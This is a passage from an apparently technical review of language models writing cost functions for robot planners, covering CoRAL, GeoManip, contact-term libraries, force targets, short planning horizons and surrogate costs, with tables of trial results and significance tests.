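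Training on the lifting task failed in a similar way. Several reward functions gave credit for the object's height only after the gripper had met a strict definition of a grasp, so the robot learned nothing from nudging the object upwards. Other setups combined rules that were poorly matched. One humanoid lost reward whenever its body dropped below 1.10 metres, and the attempt ended at 0.85 metres, which left little room to learn how to recover from a stumble.

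In ARPG, separate language-model agents define the objective, then the variables, then the constraints and finally the reward. Another agent corrects any part that gets a low confidence score. When the agents produced these parts in parallel instead, the code for the reaching task ran in all ten attempts, but no policy succeeded. With the ordered procedure, some policies still failed because the reward weights were badly balanced.

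Free-form code allows the conditions in these rewards, which a fixed menu would rule out. It is hard to tell from the code whether a condition helps or blocks learning, but this becomes clear as soon as a policy trains. The revisions in this study were based on error messages from the code, not on training results. Eureka's search would have trained a policy with each of these rewards, found a fitness near zero and moved on to another candidate.

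## Writing costs for tasks that depend on contact

A planner can get stuck in the same way as the lifting policies that received no reward until they had grasped the object. It plans only a short way ahead, and if the hand touches nothing in any of its rollouts, a cost function about the object scores them all the same.

CoRAL, which researchers at Bilkent University presented at a robotics conference in July 2026, addresses this problem by having GPT-4o propose where the robot should touch the object as well as write the cost function. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and is now several generations old.

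### Why contact is hard to plan for

Suppose a robot has to push a box to a target. *CoRAL* gives an example of a cost function that the language model might write, with this cost at each time step:

$$c = w_d\,\lVert p_{\text{target}} - p_{\text{obj}} \rVert^2 + w_c\,\mathbb{1}(\text{no contact}) + w_u\,\lVert u \rVert^2$$

The first term grows with the distance between the box and its target. The second adds a fixed amount whenever the robot is not in contact with the box. The third penalizes large actions, where the action $u$ is a change in the gripper's position and orientation.

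In this invented example, the three weights are 10, 5 and 0.01, the box is 30 centimetres from its target, and the hand is 20 centimetres from the box. The last column adds a fourth term, 5 times the squared distance from the hand to the box.

| What the hand does | Cost with three terms | Cost with attraction to the box |
|---|---|---|
| Stays still | 5.90 | 6.10 |
| Moves halfway to the box | 5.91 | 5.96 |
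| Moves 10 cm farther away | 5.91 | 6.36 |
| Touches the box | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pushes the box 10 cm closer to the target | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With three terms, a hand that has not reached the box minimises its cost by staying still. The contact term is the same at one centimetre from the box as at one metre, so it does not guide the hand closer. The planner can detect the benefit of contact only if random noise carries a rollout to the box.

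Even a lucky rollout has limited influence in CoRAL, because its temperature rule spreads the weight over about a fifth of the 256 rollouts. If one rollout touches the box and the other 255 all have the same cost, the one that touches it gets about 13% of the weight, however low its cost. The plan moves only part of the way toward contact, although the next batch of samples then starts from a better plan.

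Forces change abruptly on contact, so a robot hand that moves slightly lower can tip a box over instead of missing it. According to *Simultaneous Contact Selection and Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation with Cascaded Optimization* (2026), existing methods cannot solve the exact planning problem fast enough to use while the robot is moving, so planners approximate the contact.

More computation does not help much. In *Closed-Loop Object-Informed Control for Non-Prehensile Robot Manipulation*, Raicevic, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm push objects around obstacles. Their hand-written cost function already drew the arm's tip toward the object and kept it on the correct side for pushing. Standard MPPI with 256 rollouts still succeeded in only 25% of trials, and eight rounds of planning per step raised this to 29%.

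The researchers then added a second planner that plans a path for the object as if it could move by itself. The robot's planner tries to follow that path, and the two planners adjust to each other. Success rose to 64% in simulation. On a physical arm, it rose from 9 of 30 trials to 22. The change slowed the simulated system from nine or ten plans a second to about one.

### How CoRAL divides the work

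CoRAL also gives the planner extra guidance, but gets it from a language model.

1. A vision program called FoundationPose tracks the position and orientation of each object, using a depth camera and a 3D model of the object.
2. GPT-4o looks at a picture of the scene and guesses each object's mass and friction. The planner's simulator uses these guesses.
3. In a separate prompt, GPT-4o writes the cost function as Python code. It also names one to three small regions on each object where contact looks promising.
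4. Software picks a point from these regions, and the cost function includes a soft attraction to it.
5. MPPI plans ten times a second, looking 32 steps ahead. The controller corrects each planned action using sensor readings, including force.
6. After a set number of failed attempts, GPT-4o receives a record of what happened. It can revise the mass and friction, rewrite the cost function or propose new contact regions.
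7. When an attempt succeeds, the system stores the cost function and contact regions for similar tasks.

GPT-4o can write any cost term built from the available variables, unlike GPT-4 in Language to Rewards. To rewrite a cost function, it receives the failing code, along with the object's position and the cost at the last five steps, and returns new code and an explanation.

### A cost function for picking up a cutting board

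In CoRAL's hardest task, a cutting board lies flat on a table. The robot has to push the board until its handle sticks out over the edge, then pick it up by the handle. The appendix to *CoRAL* prints the full cost function GPT-4o wrote. A readiness score gradually shifts the weights from their values for pushing to their values for picking as the handle clears the edge and the board comes to rest.

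| What the term measures | Weight when pushing | Weight when picking |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from gripper to pushing point | 12 | 0 |
| Distance from gripper to handle | 0 | 20 |
| Overhang of the handle, from 0 to 1 | −18 | 0 |
| No contact with the board | 22 | 0 |
| Sideways drift of the board | 10 | 0 |
| Rotation of the board | 8 | 0 |
| Error in the gripper's orientation | 0 | 28 |
| Height of the board above its start | 0 | −32 |
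| Squared size of the last action | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A negative weight rewards the quantity it multiplies. The balance between the pushing terms makes sense, since losing contact adds 22 to the cost and overhang can lower it by at most 18. The balance between the picking terms is more doubtful. Lifting the board by 10 centimetres lowers the cost by 3.2, about as much as turning the gripper 6.5 degrees closer to its desired orientation.

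Two terms may have no effect. The step count adds the same amount to every rollout, so it cannot affect MPPI's choice. If the simulator does not report whether the gripper is touching the board, the code treats the gripper as touching it, so the contact penalty would always be zero, without any error message.

None of the terms measures force. None mentions closing the fingers either, although the board can rise only if the gripper holds it.

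### Six tasks with ten trials each

Cicek and colleagues tested CoRAL in simulation on two ordinary pick-and-place tasks and four that depend on contact. They varied the objects' starting positions, masses and friction between trials. The table shows successes out of ten.

| Task | CoRAL | Language to Rewards | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Expert, one cost | Expert, state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
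| Pick up a box | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pick and place in clutter | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Push and pick up a cutting board | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Push with constant force | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Flip a box | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Flip a box against a wall | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are vision-language-action policies from 2025. For the single-cost column, a human expert wrote one cost function per task. For the state machine, the expert could write a different cost function for each phase and specify when to switch between them.

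Across the four contact tasks, CoRAL succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, Language to Rewards in 10, the expert's single cost functions in 21, and the state machines in 37. CoRAL and the single cost function each succeeded nine times at flipping a box, although Cicek and colleagues write that CoRAL did better.

The methods were tested under unequal conditions. The two policies were trained on a different benchmark and not on the contact tasks. The expert tuned the cost functions in a separate environment and could not change them afterwards, while CoRAL could revise its own after failing.

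Ten trials per task can detect only large differences between methods. According to the intervals Je-Gal and colleagues list, one success in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 40%. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares pairs of robot success counts with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

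| Comparison | Successes | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Wall flip, CoRAL and Language to Rewards | 7 and 1 | 2% |
| Cutting board, CoRAL and Language to Rewards | 5 and 0 | 3% |
| Box flip, CoRAL and Language to Rewards | 9 and 4 | 6% |
| Constant force, CoRAL and Language to Rewards | 9 and 5 | 14% |
| Wall flip, CoRAL and expert state machine | 7 and 9 | 58% |

CoRAL was therefore probably better than Language to Rewards at flipping the box against the wall, but we can't tell from these trials whether the expert's state machine was better than CoRAL. Over all four contact tasks, the gap between 30 and 10 successes is far too large to be luck. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. *Physical AI* (2026) says that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

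These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. CoRAL's memory can carry a successful plan from one trial to the next, so its later trials may have benefited from earlier successes. Without the memory, CoRAL succeeded at the wall flip five times instead of seven, and in 23 of the 40 contact trials overall, which is still clearly better than 10.

### Where the advantage comes from

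Cicek and colleagues also removed other parts of the system. Language to Rewards is in the last row for comparison.

| Version | Board | Constant force | Box flip | Wall flip | Two pick-and-place tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoRAL | 5/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 7/10 | 20/20 |
| No memory | 2/10 | 9/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 19/20 |
| No revision after failure | 0/10 | 6/10 | 4/10 | 2/10 | 13/20 |
| One prompt for both vision and planning | 0/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 2/20 |
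| GPT-4o estimates the poses | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/20 |
| Language to Rewards | 0/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 19/20 |

Without revision, CoRAL still had free-form cost functions and contact regions, but it did only about as well on the contact tasks as Language to Rewards, with 12 successes against 10. Most of CoRAL's advantage therefore seems to come from diagnosing its failures and trying again. The comparison would have been more informative if Language to Rewards had been able to do the same.

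The version without revision successfully picked an object out of clutter three times, while Language to Rewards did so nine times. GPT-4o's first free-form cost function was apparently often wrong, even for this fairly ordinary task.

A separate test of the contact region used the wall flip. With the region, the robot needed 32 control steps and its gripper travelled 1.33 metres. Without it, the robot needed 199 steps and its gripper travelled 3.69 metres, wandering through irrelevant parts of the workspace. Cicek and colleagues report one pair of figures for each measure and no spread, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the pushing example would predict an effect in this direction, because an attraction term makes the cost reflect progress toward the object before contact.

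The CoRAL paper describes the version without a region as equivalent to Language to Rewards. That seems unfair, because Language to Rewards programs usually contain a term that brings the palm to the object. CoRAL's region adds a particular place on the object, in this case a corner of the box.

In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning, rather than a language model, chooses the contact points. A cost term pulls the robot's fingertips toward those points, and the planner computes the motion about 100 times a second.

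### Errors in mass, friction and pose

A flat object starts to slide when the push exceeds roughly its mass times gravity times the friction coefficient. In one test, Cicek and colleagues deliberately gave the planner a mass of 2.0 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.9 for a cutting board whose true values were 0.25 kilograms and 0.5. With the wrong values, the force needed to move the board comes out at about 17.7 newtons instead of 1.2. After several revisions, GPT-4o's estimates came close to the true values, both in simulation and on the physical robot.

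GPT-4o's initial estimates from pictures were poor. Over 100 simulated boards weighing between 0.4 and 0.8 kilograms, its average error was 0.29 kilograms. Someone who knew the range and always answered 0.6 would have an average error of 0.10. Four rounds of revision reduced GPT-4o's error to 0.11. Its error in friction fell from 0.14 to 0.06, slightly better than the 0.075 from always guessing the middle of the friction range.

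Cicek and colleagues then gave the planner true values in place of estimates on the cutting-board task.

| What the planner knew | Successes |
|---|---|
| First guesses of mass and friction, never revised | 2/10 |
| Revised guesses | 5/10 |
| True mass and friction | 5/10 |
| True poses | 7/10 |
| True poses, mass and friction | 8/10 |

They conclude that pose errors are the main bottleneck. The difference between five and seven successes is weak evidence for this, but there is a good physical reason to expect it. If the mass is wrong, the board slides too far or not far enough, and the planner can correct for that after the next measurement, whereas a wrong pose makes every rollout start from the wrong place.

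The tracker failed mostly when the gripper touched the board and blocked the camera's view. Its error was below 5 millimetres in 88.2% of frames, but its average error was 13.2 millimetres. If that average is over all frames, the error in the remaining frames must have averaged at least 70 millimetres.

### Mistakes in the language model's cost functions

Failures came from the cost weights as well as the pose tracker. After GPT-4o produced weights in a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the researchers asked it to justify the importance of each term and to keep the weights in a comparable range, typically 0.1 to 10. The published cost function for the cutting board does not keep to that range, and the prompt in the appendix asks only for "reasonable magnitudes".

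GPT-4o also wrote incomplete conditions for switching phases. For the cutting board, a condition might have the robot switch from pushing to picking as soon as the edge of the board passed the edge of the table. The gripper would then reach for a handle that was still mostly on the table. A better condition requires enough of the handle to stick out and the board to have stopped moving. Such errors occurred in fewer than 10% of trials, but they did more harm than small errors in the weights.

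After repeated failures at the wall flip, GPT-4o wrote that its cost function had put too little weight on the penalty for the box's orientation error and on the rewards for wall contact and lifting. It raised all three weights, adjusted the distance penalties and relaxed the threshold for the orientation reward. Cicek and colleagues call the diagnosis correct. A person can read an explanation like this, which is an advantage over a policy that fails without one, but the explanation can differ from the code, as it did with Eureka's speed penalty.

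### Results on a physical arm

On a real robot arm, CoRAL picked up the cutting board in four of ten trials. It pushed with constant force in nine, flipped the box in seven and flipped it against the wall in six. It succeeded every time on both pick-and-place tasks. Trials averaged 9 to 25 seconds, depending on the task.

These results are close to those in simulation, but six motion-capture cameras supplied the object poses instead of FoundationPose, which had caused the most trouble in simulation. The researchers also didn't run any of the other methods on the real arm.

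### GeoManip and geometry without force

Tang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *GeoManip*, also used GPT-4o to write cost functions, but theirs describe only geometry. GPT-4o divides a task into stages and states in words how parts of objects should line up. For cutting a carrot, the blade should be perpendicular to the carrot and its centre directly above the carrot's centre. GPT-4o then translates each statement into code. For a blade across a cucumber, an example in the prompt uses

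$$c = 5\,(1 - |a \cdot n|)$$

where $a$ is the direction of the cucumber's axis and $n$ is the direction at right angles to the flat of the blade. The cost is zero when the two line up. Tang and colleagues call these statements geometric constraints, but the solver treats them as soft cost terms. It looks for the gripper position and rotation with the lowest average cost, with small penalties for moving far.

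GeoManip's solver assumes that a held object moves rigidly with the gripper, and it does not simulate contact. This avoids CoRAL's planning problem, but GeoManip therefore cannot predict whether an object will slip, slide or tip over.

On a physical arm, GeoManip succeeded at pick-and-place in nine of ten trials, pouring in seven, opening things in six and stirring in four. OpenVLA, a 2024 policy that the team trained further on 30 demonstrations per task, succeeded in three, two, one and none of the trials, in the same order. In simulation, GeoManip cut a carrot in two of five trials.

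A purely geometric cost is often enough when the object stops the motion. GeoManip pressed buttons in 73% to 80% of simulated trials. An example in its prompt defines pressing as moving the centre of the gripper to the centre of the button, which the gripper may be unable to reach. The arm presses the button because it keeps pushing toward that point, and the force depends on the arm's stiffness. If the gripper stops a centimetre short, the force is 5 newtons at a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and 50 newtons at 5,000.

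The prompt's example for chopping likewise ends with the blade one centimetre above the table. It leaves out how hard to press and what to do if the vegetable resists. In another demonstration, a banana slipped out of the gripper. When shown the failure, GPT-4o added a requirement to grasp the banana near its centre. That worked, but a different grip force might have worked too, and GeoManip's cost functions cannot specify grip force.

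### A library of contact terms

A cost function can describe contact more directly. *Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol, a 2026 model, a fixed library of twelve cost terms. One is satisfied when both fingers touch an object, and another when they do not. A third, for tool use, penalizes the robot for touching the target directly and can require the tool to touch it.

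The team tested the system on placing an eraser on a box, tilting a cup, pushing a box and pushing a box with the eraser. All methods that use a language model to write costs or constraints ran on GPT-5.6-sol.

| Method | Successes in simulation |
|---|---|
| Library, with up to two revisions | 36/40 |
| CoRAL, as rebuilt by Lu and colleagues | 31/40 |
| ReKep, which relates points on objects | 17/40 |
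| Language to Rewards | 11/40 |
| π0.5 | 10/40 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0/40 |

The top figure counts a trial as a success if any of up to three attempts worked. On the first attempt alone, the library version succeeded in 26 of 40 trials, compared with 14 when GPT-5.6-sol wrote free-form cost functions instead. So the fixed library still helped a model two years newer than GPT-4o, at least on these four tasks.

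Contact terms can also be wrong. In one trial, the last stage written by GPT-5.6-sol still included the term for holding the eraser, so the gripper did not put it down. The next revision removed the term, and the robot placed the eraser and let go.

Programs that had worked in simulation succeeded in 32 of 40 trials on a physical arm. In the three tasks that required a grasp, most failures came from poor grasps. Lu and colleagues suspect that the simulator's friction estimates were far off. A 3D-printed cup, for example, slipped out of a grasp that was stable in simulation.

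This is compatible with CoRAL's finding that friction matters less than pose, because errors in friction have different consequences in the two tasks. The planner can push a board again if it slides a little too far, but if the friction is too low for a grasp, the cup falls, and the system of Lu and colleagues has no explicit way to return to an earlier stage.

### Giving the controller a force target

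In CoRAL's constant-force task, the instructions to GPT-4o included a target range of about 5 newtons, and the real arm stayed within it in the published trial. A cost function can easily express this goal, for instance by penalizing the squared difference between the predicted force and 5 newtons, but predicting the force is difficult. If a surface pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre of compression, a pose error of one millimetre can change the force by 10 newtons, twice the target. CoRAL's controller therefore also uses measured forces to correct its actions.

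The alternative is to give the force target directly to a fast controller. *Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that wipes a board while pressing on it with 15 newtons. The controller follows a path along the board and regulates the force perpendicular to the board, with a typical error of about 2 newtons. For plugging in connectors, *ContactDP* (2026) makes the arm stiff sideways, to keep the plug aligned, and soft in the direction of insertion, which a target position alone can't specify.

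Language models can choose such settings. In *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026), a vision-language model sets the arm's stiffness according to whether the arm is approaching, touching or withdrawing. It receives force readings as well as images because it cannot reliably detect contact from images alone. In *Unfettered Forceful Skill Acquisition with Physical Reasoning and Coordinate Frame Labeling* (2025), Xie, Conway and colleagues asked vision-language models for forces and torques instead of paths, and the robots succeeded in 51% of 220 trials. Learned policies can also produce force targets. *CW-WAM* (2026) predicts a force and torque along with each movement, so newer policies may not fail as the two older ones did in CoRAL's tests.

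The strongest results with a language model come from a system without a cost function. In *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra chooses short movements directly, using camera images, force readings and, on one of the two arms, touch sensors. It also sets a force limit, which is lower while the arm searches for a surface and higher while it pushes a plug into place. The controller splits each movement into small steps and leaves out any part that would increase a force already above the limit.

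In 150 trials with 15 types of connector, the robot fully inserted the connector 136 times. It also succeeded in all 70 trials of other tasks, such as peeling vegetables and wiping a whiteboard. But insertions were slow, averaging over six minutes, and about 90% of that time went to observation and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. The controller can still react to a change in contact during a movement, long before the model makes its next decision.

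## Tasks that outlast the planner's horizon

For tasks such as pushing a box with an eraser, Lu and colleagues used a planner that simulates 1.2 seconds ahead, but the robot had up to 20 seconds to finish. A cost function can specify the goal of such a task correctly and still fail, because the total cost includes the penalty for an action but not any benefit that comes after the horizon.

### A detour around a wall

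In this invented example, a robot stands in a dead end, with walls in front of it and on both sides. Its target is two metres straight ahead, beyond the front wall. The robot can move one metre per second forwards, backwards or sideways, and the cost function adds up its straight-line distance to the target at the end of each second. To reach the target, the robot has to back up one metre, move one metre sideways, drive three metres forwards and move one metre back across.

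| Second | Distance to target on the detour | Total cost so far, detour | Total cost so far, standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 12.0 |

With a horizon of five seconds or less, the lowest-cost plan is to stand still. Replanning does not help, because each new plan starts from the same place. With a horizon of six seconds, the detour has a lower cost than standing still, so the robot backs out. *DRPA-MPPI* (2025) reports the same problem for robots that navigate without a map. Standard MPPI gets stuck behind concave obstacles because low-cost detours are hard to find within the horizon.

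A longer horizon requires more simulation, and each extra step adds more actions to optimize. A terminal cost or an intermediate goal can change what the planner chooses without extending the horizon. The next table shows what a planner with a one-second horizon would compare.

| What the planner minimizes | Standing still | Backing up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target | 2.0 | 3.0 | Stand still |
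| The same plus a terminal cost | 2.0 + 10.8 = 12.8 | 3.0 + 7.8 = 10.8 | Back up |
| Distance to a point outside the dead end | 1.4 | 1.0 | Back up |

The terminal cost here is the cost of the rest of the best route, so setting it requires knowing that route already or having a good estimate of its cost. The intermediate goal, a single point one metre behind the robot's start and one metre to the side, is easier to supply, but it needs a rule for when to switch to the real target. If the switch comes after the robot has backed up but before it has moved sideways, the quickest way to reduce the straight-line distance to the target is to drive back into the dead end.

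In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) use a simple example to prove that neither better predictions nor a better search would free the robot. The state moves along the parabola $y = x^2$ from $x = -1.5$ towards a goal at $x = 2$, and one plan can advance $x$ by at most 0.625. The squared distance to the goal rises throughout the largest possible advance, from 15.3 to 18.7, so even a planner that predicts exactly and always finds the best plan will never move. With six intermediate targets on the same curve, it reaches the goal.

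### Giving the planner a cost that differs from the true one

Engineers usually give the planner the cost function that describes the task, sometimes with a terminal cost added. Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, argue that a different function often works better. They distinguish the true cost $C$, which scores what the robot does over the whole task, from a surrogate cost that the planner minimizes. The best surrogate has the weights $\theta'$ that solve

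$$\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C\big(s_t, a_t(\theta')\big)\right]$$

where $a_t(\theta')$ is the action that the robot carries out when its planner uses those weights, and $T$ is the length of the task. The planner still simulates only a few steps, but the true cost judges the whole run.

The researchers looked for these weights with CMA-ES, a search method that samples sets of weights, keeps the ones that do well and samples again near them. They tested each set on a simulated car for a whole scenario and stopped after 85 sets. The planner had a horizon of five steps, and the scenarios lasted 15 or 20 steps. All the cost functions used the same terms, which covered speed, collisions, leaving the road and the car's position relative to the lanes.

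In one scenario, a slower car is ahead in the same lane. Overtaking has the lower true cost, but crossing the lane line adds cost immediately, and the planner looks only five steps ahead, too few for the extra speed to make up for it. When it uses the true cost, the planner therefore slows down and stays behind. The surrogate penalizes driving in the centre of the lane. This makes no sense as a description of good driving, but it gets the car to change lanes, and the true cost of the run fell by 86%.

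A learned terminal cost also helped in this scenario, reducing the true cost by 60% without the surrogate and by 80% with it. Jain and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. But if these reductions are measured from the same baseline as the 86%, the combination did slightly worse than the surrogate alone.

A surrogate can compensate for a planner's limited search as well as for its short horizon. In another scenario, the car has to move to the right lane, but a second car is in the way, so it needs to slow down and merge behind it. This planner improves its plan by gradient descent, which finds only small changes from its starting guess, so the car stays on the left. A surrogate with a larger penalty for distance from the right lane and a smaller one for collisions reduced the true cost by 24%. A person who checked these weights before the drive would have good reason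 to object to the smaller collision penalty, even though the car drove better with it in this scenario.

In one case, a slow car straddles two lanes and is equally likely to move into either. The robot's car is behind it, also between the lanes. The best behaviour is to keep going until the other driver picks a lane, then take the free one. MPC cannot plan this because each plan is a fixed sequence of actions that doesn't account for later replanning.

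Suppose, using invented numbers, that ending up behind the slow car costs 10, slowing down costs 4 and staying on the lane line a moment longer costs 1. Committing to either lane now costs 5 on average, so the planner slows down. Waiting and then choosing would cost only 1, but no fixed sequence of steering commands can describe that plan. In the experiment, the car slowed down and picked a lane arbitrarily when it used the true cost. The surrogate cost reduced the penalty for being on the lane line and raised the penalty for driving too slowly, so the car kept its speed until the other driver had chosen, which lowered the true cost by 49%.

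Surrogates also compensated for errors in the planner's model. When the researchers added wind that the planner did not simulate, the search found weights that did about as well as those found without wind.

A surrogate tuned on one situation can fail in another. For overtaking and merging, weights tuned on a single starting position also worked on 24 new ones. In the scenario with the undecided driver, weights tuned on fewer than five starting positions often did worse than the true cost.

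### What this asks of a language model

Someone who asks for a fast, safe drive describes the true cost. A language model can translate the request perfectly and still produce a cost function that leaves the car stuck behind a slow one. To write a good surrogate cost, the model would need to account for the task, the planner's horizon, search method and starting guess, and the simulator's errors. Some earlier cost terms already do part of this, such as the one in Language to Rewards that brings the hand to the drawer handle.

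The alternative is to run the planner with the cost function and then revise the function. Lu and colleagues tested both approaches with GPT-5.6-sol. In a self-review, the model checked its program before any simulation, including whether each stage could start from the state in which the previous one ends. After a failed simulation, the model received the stages reached, the last measurements for each completion condition and six snapshots of the run.

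| Simulated runs before success or giving up | Successes without self-review | Successes with self-review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20/40 | 26/40 |
| 2 | 31/40 | 34/40 |
| 3 | 36/40 | 36/40 |
| 6 | 38/40 | 39/40 |

Self-review helped on the first run, but its advantage had disappeared by the third. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model can find inconsistencies by reading the program, but can detect a slipping grasp only when the planner runs the program. With simulation, the language model also doesn't have to work out the planner's limits in advance.

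### Changing only the objective

Experiments with learned world models isolate the effect of the cost function especially well. Such a model encodes a camera image as a list of numbers and predicts how the robot's actions change the list. The planner typically looks for actions whose predicted final list is closest to the encoded image of the goal. In the following experiments, the costs are distances in the encoding or functions that researchers computed or trained from data, and none were written by a language model.

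*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied LeWorldModel, a 2026 world model, in a simulated environment with two rooms and a door between them. The planner, which simulates 25 steps ahead, reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Bad predictions could not explain the drop, because even 75 steps ahead the model's error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

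The problem was the cost function, which measured the distance between encoded images. This distance stopped rising at about 80 units of true distance and fell slightly beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal could lower a plan's cost. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

Singh tried two replacements for this cost without retraining the world model. One decodes the agent's position from the image encoding and measures its distance to the goal's position. The other is a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two images. The table shows success on goals 100 steps away, with 50 attempts each.

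| Cost of a plan's final state | Singh's reproduction of the model | The developers' released model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between encoded images | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

In the reproduction, the planner with the learned cost also reached 98% of goals 25 steps away, so success no longer fell with distance, even though the horizon was still 25 steps. Like the terminal cost in the dead-end example, the learned cost estimates how much of the route remains after the plan ends. It is 24% higher for two points on opposite sides of the wall than for two points equally far apart in the same room, whereas the distance between decoded positions ignores the wall.

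With the developers' model, the simpler cost performed much better. Singh had first trained the small network on real images, but the planner applies it to predicted ones, and the developers' model predicts less accurately. The network's error was 74% higher on the model's predictions than on real images. Training on both kinds of image reduced this gap to 11%, and the 34% in the table was measured after that correction. The decoded position comes from a linear formula, which Singh argues tolerates such errors better. A more expressive cost is therefore not always safer to plan with. The study covers only one environment and one training run per model.

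*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also supports the main finding, on more tasks. It measured distance along chains of similar training images instead of directly between two images. At the longest distances tested, success rose from 27% to 95% in the two rooms and from 81% to 100% for reaching with an arm. Quadrupling the number of candidate plans under the old cost added at most 3.2 percentage points. But success rose only from 35% to 51% for moving a cube and from 13% to 28% for pushing a T-shaped block. The paper notes that a gripper a few millimetres from a cube cannot lift it, even though the image is almost the same as one in which the gripper holds the cube.

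Intermediate goals can help as much as a better distance. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) raised success from 12% to 85% in a simulated maze with goals 200 steps away. They aimed each plan at a recorded image about six moves ahead on a route to the goal. Doubling the horizon while aiming at the final goal left success at 12%, because the longer plans still ended where the cost could not rank them. In a related test, placing the intermediate goals twelve moves ahead reduced success from 83% to 35%.

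### One instruction after another

A person can supply the intermediate goals by giving a new instruction whenever they judge that a stage is finished, as in the apple-and-drawer dialogue of Yu and colleagues. If the instruction to close the drawer came while the hand was still inside, the new program would replace the old cost function, and the planner would start closing the drawer on the hand. The person would see the mistake at once and could correct it in words. A late instruction does less harm, since the robot keeps pursuing the finished stage. The drawback of this method is that somebody has to watch the whole task.

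### A cost for each stage

The system of Lu and colleagues automates the switch. For each stage, GPT-5.6-sol chooses running costs, which apply throughout the simulated plan, and terminal costs, which apply to its last state. It also sets a threshold $\tau$ for each terminal cost. If $r$ is the error in some quantity and $s$ a scale in the same units, the two kinds of cost are

$$c_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{1 + (r/s)^2} - 1, \qquad c_{\text{end}} = \left(\frac{\max(0,\, r - \tau)}{s}\right)^2$$

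The terminal cost is zero once the error is within the threshold. A separate verifier checks the current state against the same thresholds and starts the next stage when all are met. For example, the stage in which the robot carries the eraser ends once both fingers touch the eraser and its centre is within 10 millimetres of a point above the box. The eraser should also be parallel to the top of the box, but only a running cost covers this, so the stage can end while the eraser is still tilted.

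A threshold that is too strict keeps the robot in a stage until its time runs out. One that is too loose starts the next stage from a state where the robot cannot complete it, as with the early switch from pushing to picking in *CoRAL*. The verifier also never returns to an earlier stage. If the eraser slips after the grasping stage, the robot can pick it up again only if a later stage happens to include the term for holding it.

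Allowing the robot to go back a stage can also make it switch repeatedly between two cost functions. This would happen if, for example, a stage counts as complete when the error is below 10 millimetres and the measurement fluctuates between 9 and 11. *VLS* (2026), a system that steers a trained policy with stage rewards, prevents this by using separate upper and lower thresholds, much as a thermostat does. When its switching signal triggers, a vision-language model looks at the result and either selects the next stage's reward or keeps the current one.

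### Searching over whole programs

The third approach plans all the stages before the robot moves. *Meta-Optimization and Program Search using Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Shcherba, Cobo-Briesewitz et al., 2025) divides the planning into three nested searches.

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, writes a program that specifies a sequence of motion constraints, such as two pushes with given start and end points. It also guesses the numbers in the program.
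2. CMA-ES adjusts the numbers. It simulates the resulting motion and scores it with a task cost that engineers wrote.
3. For each set of numbers, a gradient-based solver finds a smooth motion that satisfies the constraints.

GPT-4o-mini then receives the lowest cost found, the final state and a target cost, and can rewrite the program up to twice. The pushing tasks allowed 1,500 sets of numbers per program. The task cost scores the complete motion, so a push that first moves a block away from its target can still lead to a low cost in the same evaluation.

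The prompt includes a sample program for pushing that shows why it helps to tune the numbers. The program uses the target's $x$ coordinate where it should use $y$, so the push ends 10 centimetres off. The optimizer can cancel this error by setting the program's adjustable offset for the end point to −0.1 metres.

Shcherba and colleagues tested the method on three pushing tasks, including moving a block around a wall, and three drawing tasks on a tilted whiteboard. On all six, it did at least as well as Code as Policies and PRoC3S, a 2024 system that samples the numbers at random. Each result is an average of five runs. In a separate comparison of ways to tune the numbers, random sampling did better than CMA-ES and the other methods on the wall task.

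In this method, each push starts when the planned motion reaches it, without a measurement to trigger it. In simulation, a badly placed or badly timed push leads to a high task cost, and the optimizer can correct it. On the physical arm, if the first push leaves the block short of its expected position, the second still starts at the planned position and may miss the block. The paper describes no check for this during execution, and Shcherba and colleagues report that the physical setup needed careful calibration.

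## What an optimizer does with a wrong cost function

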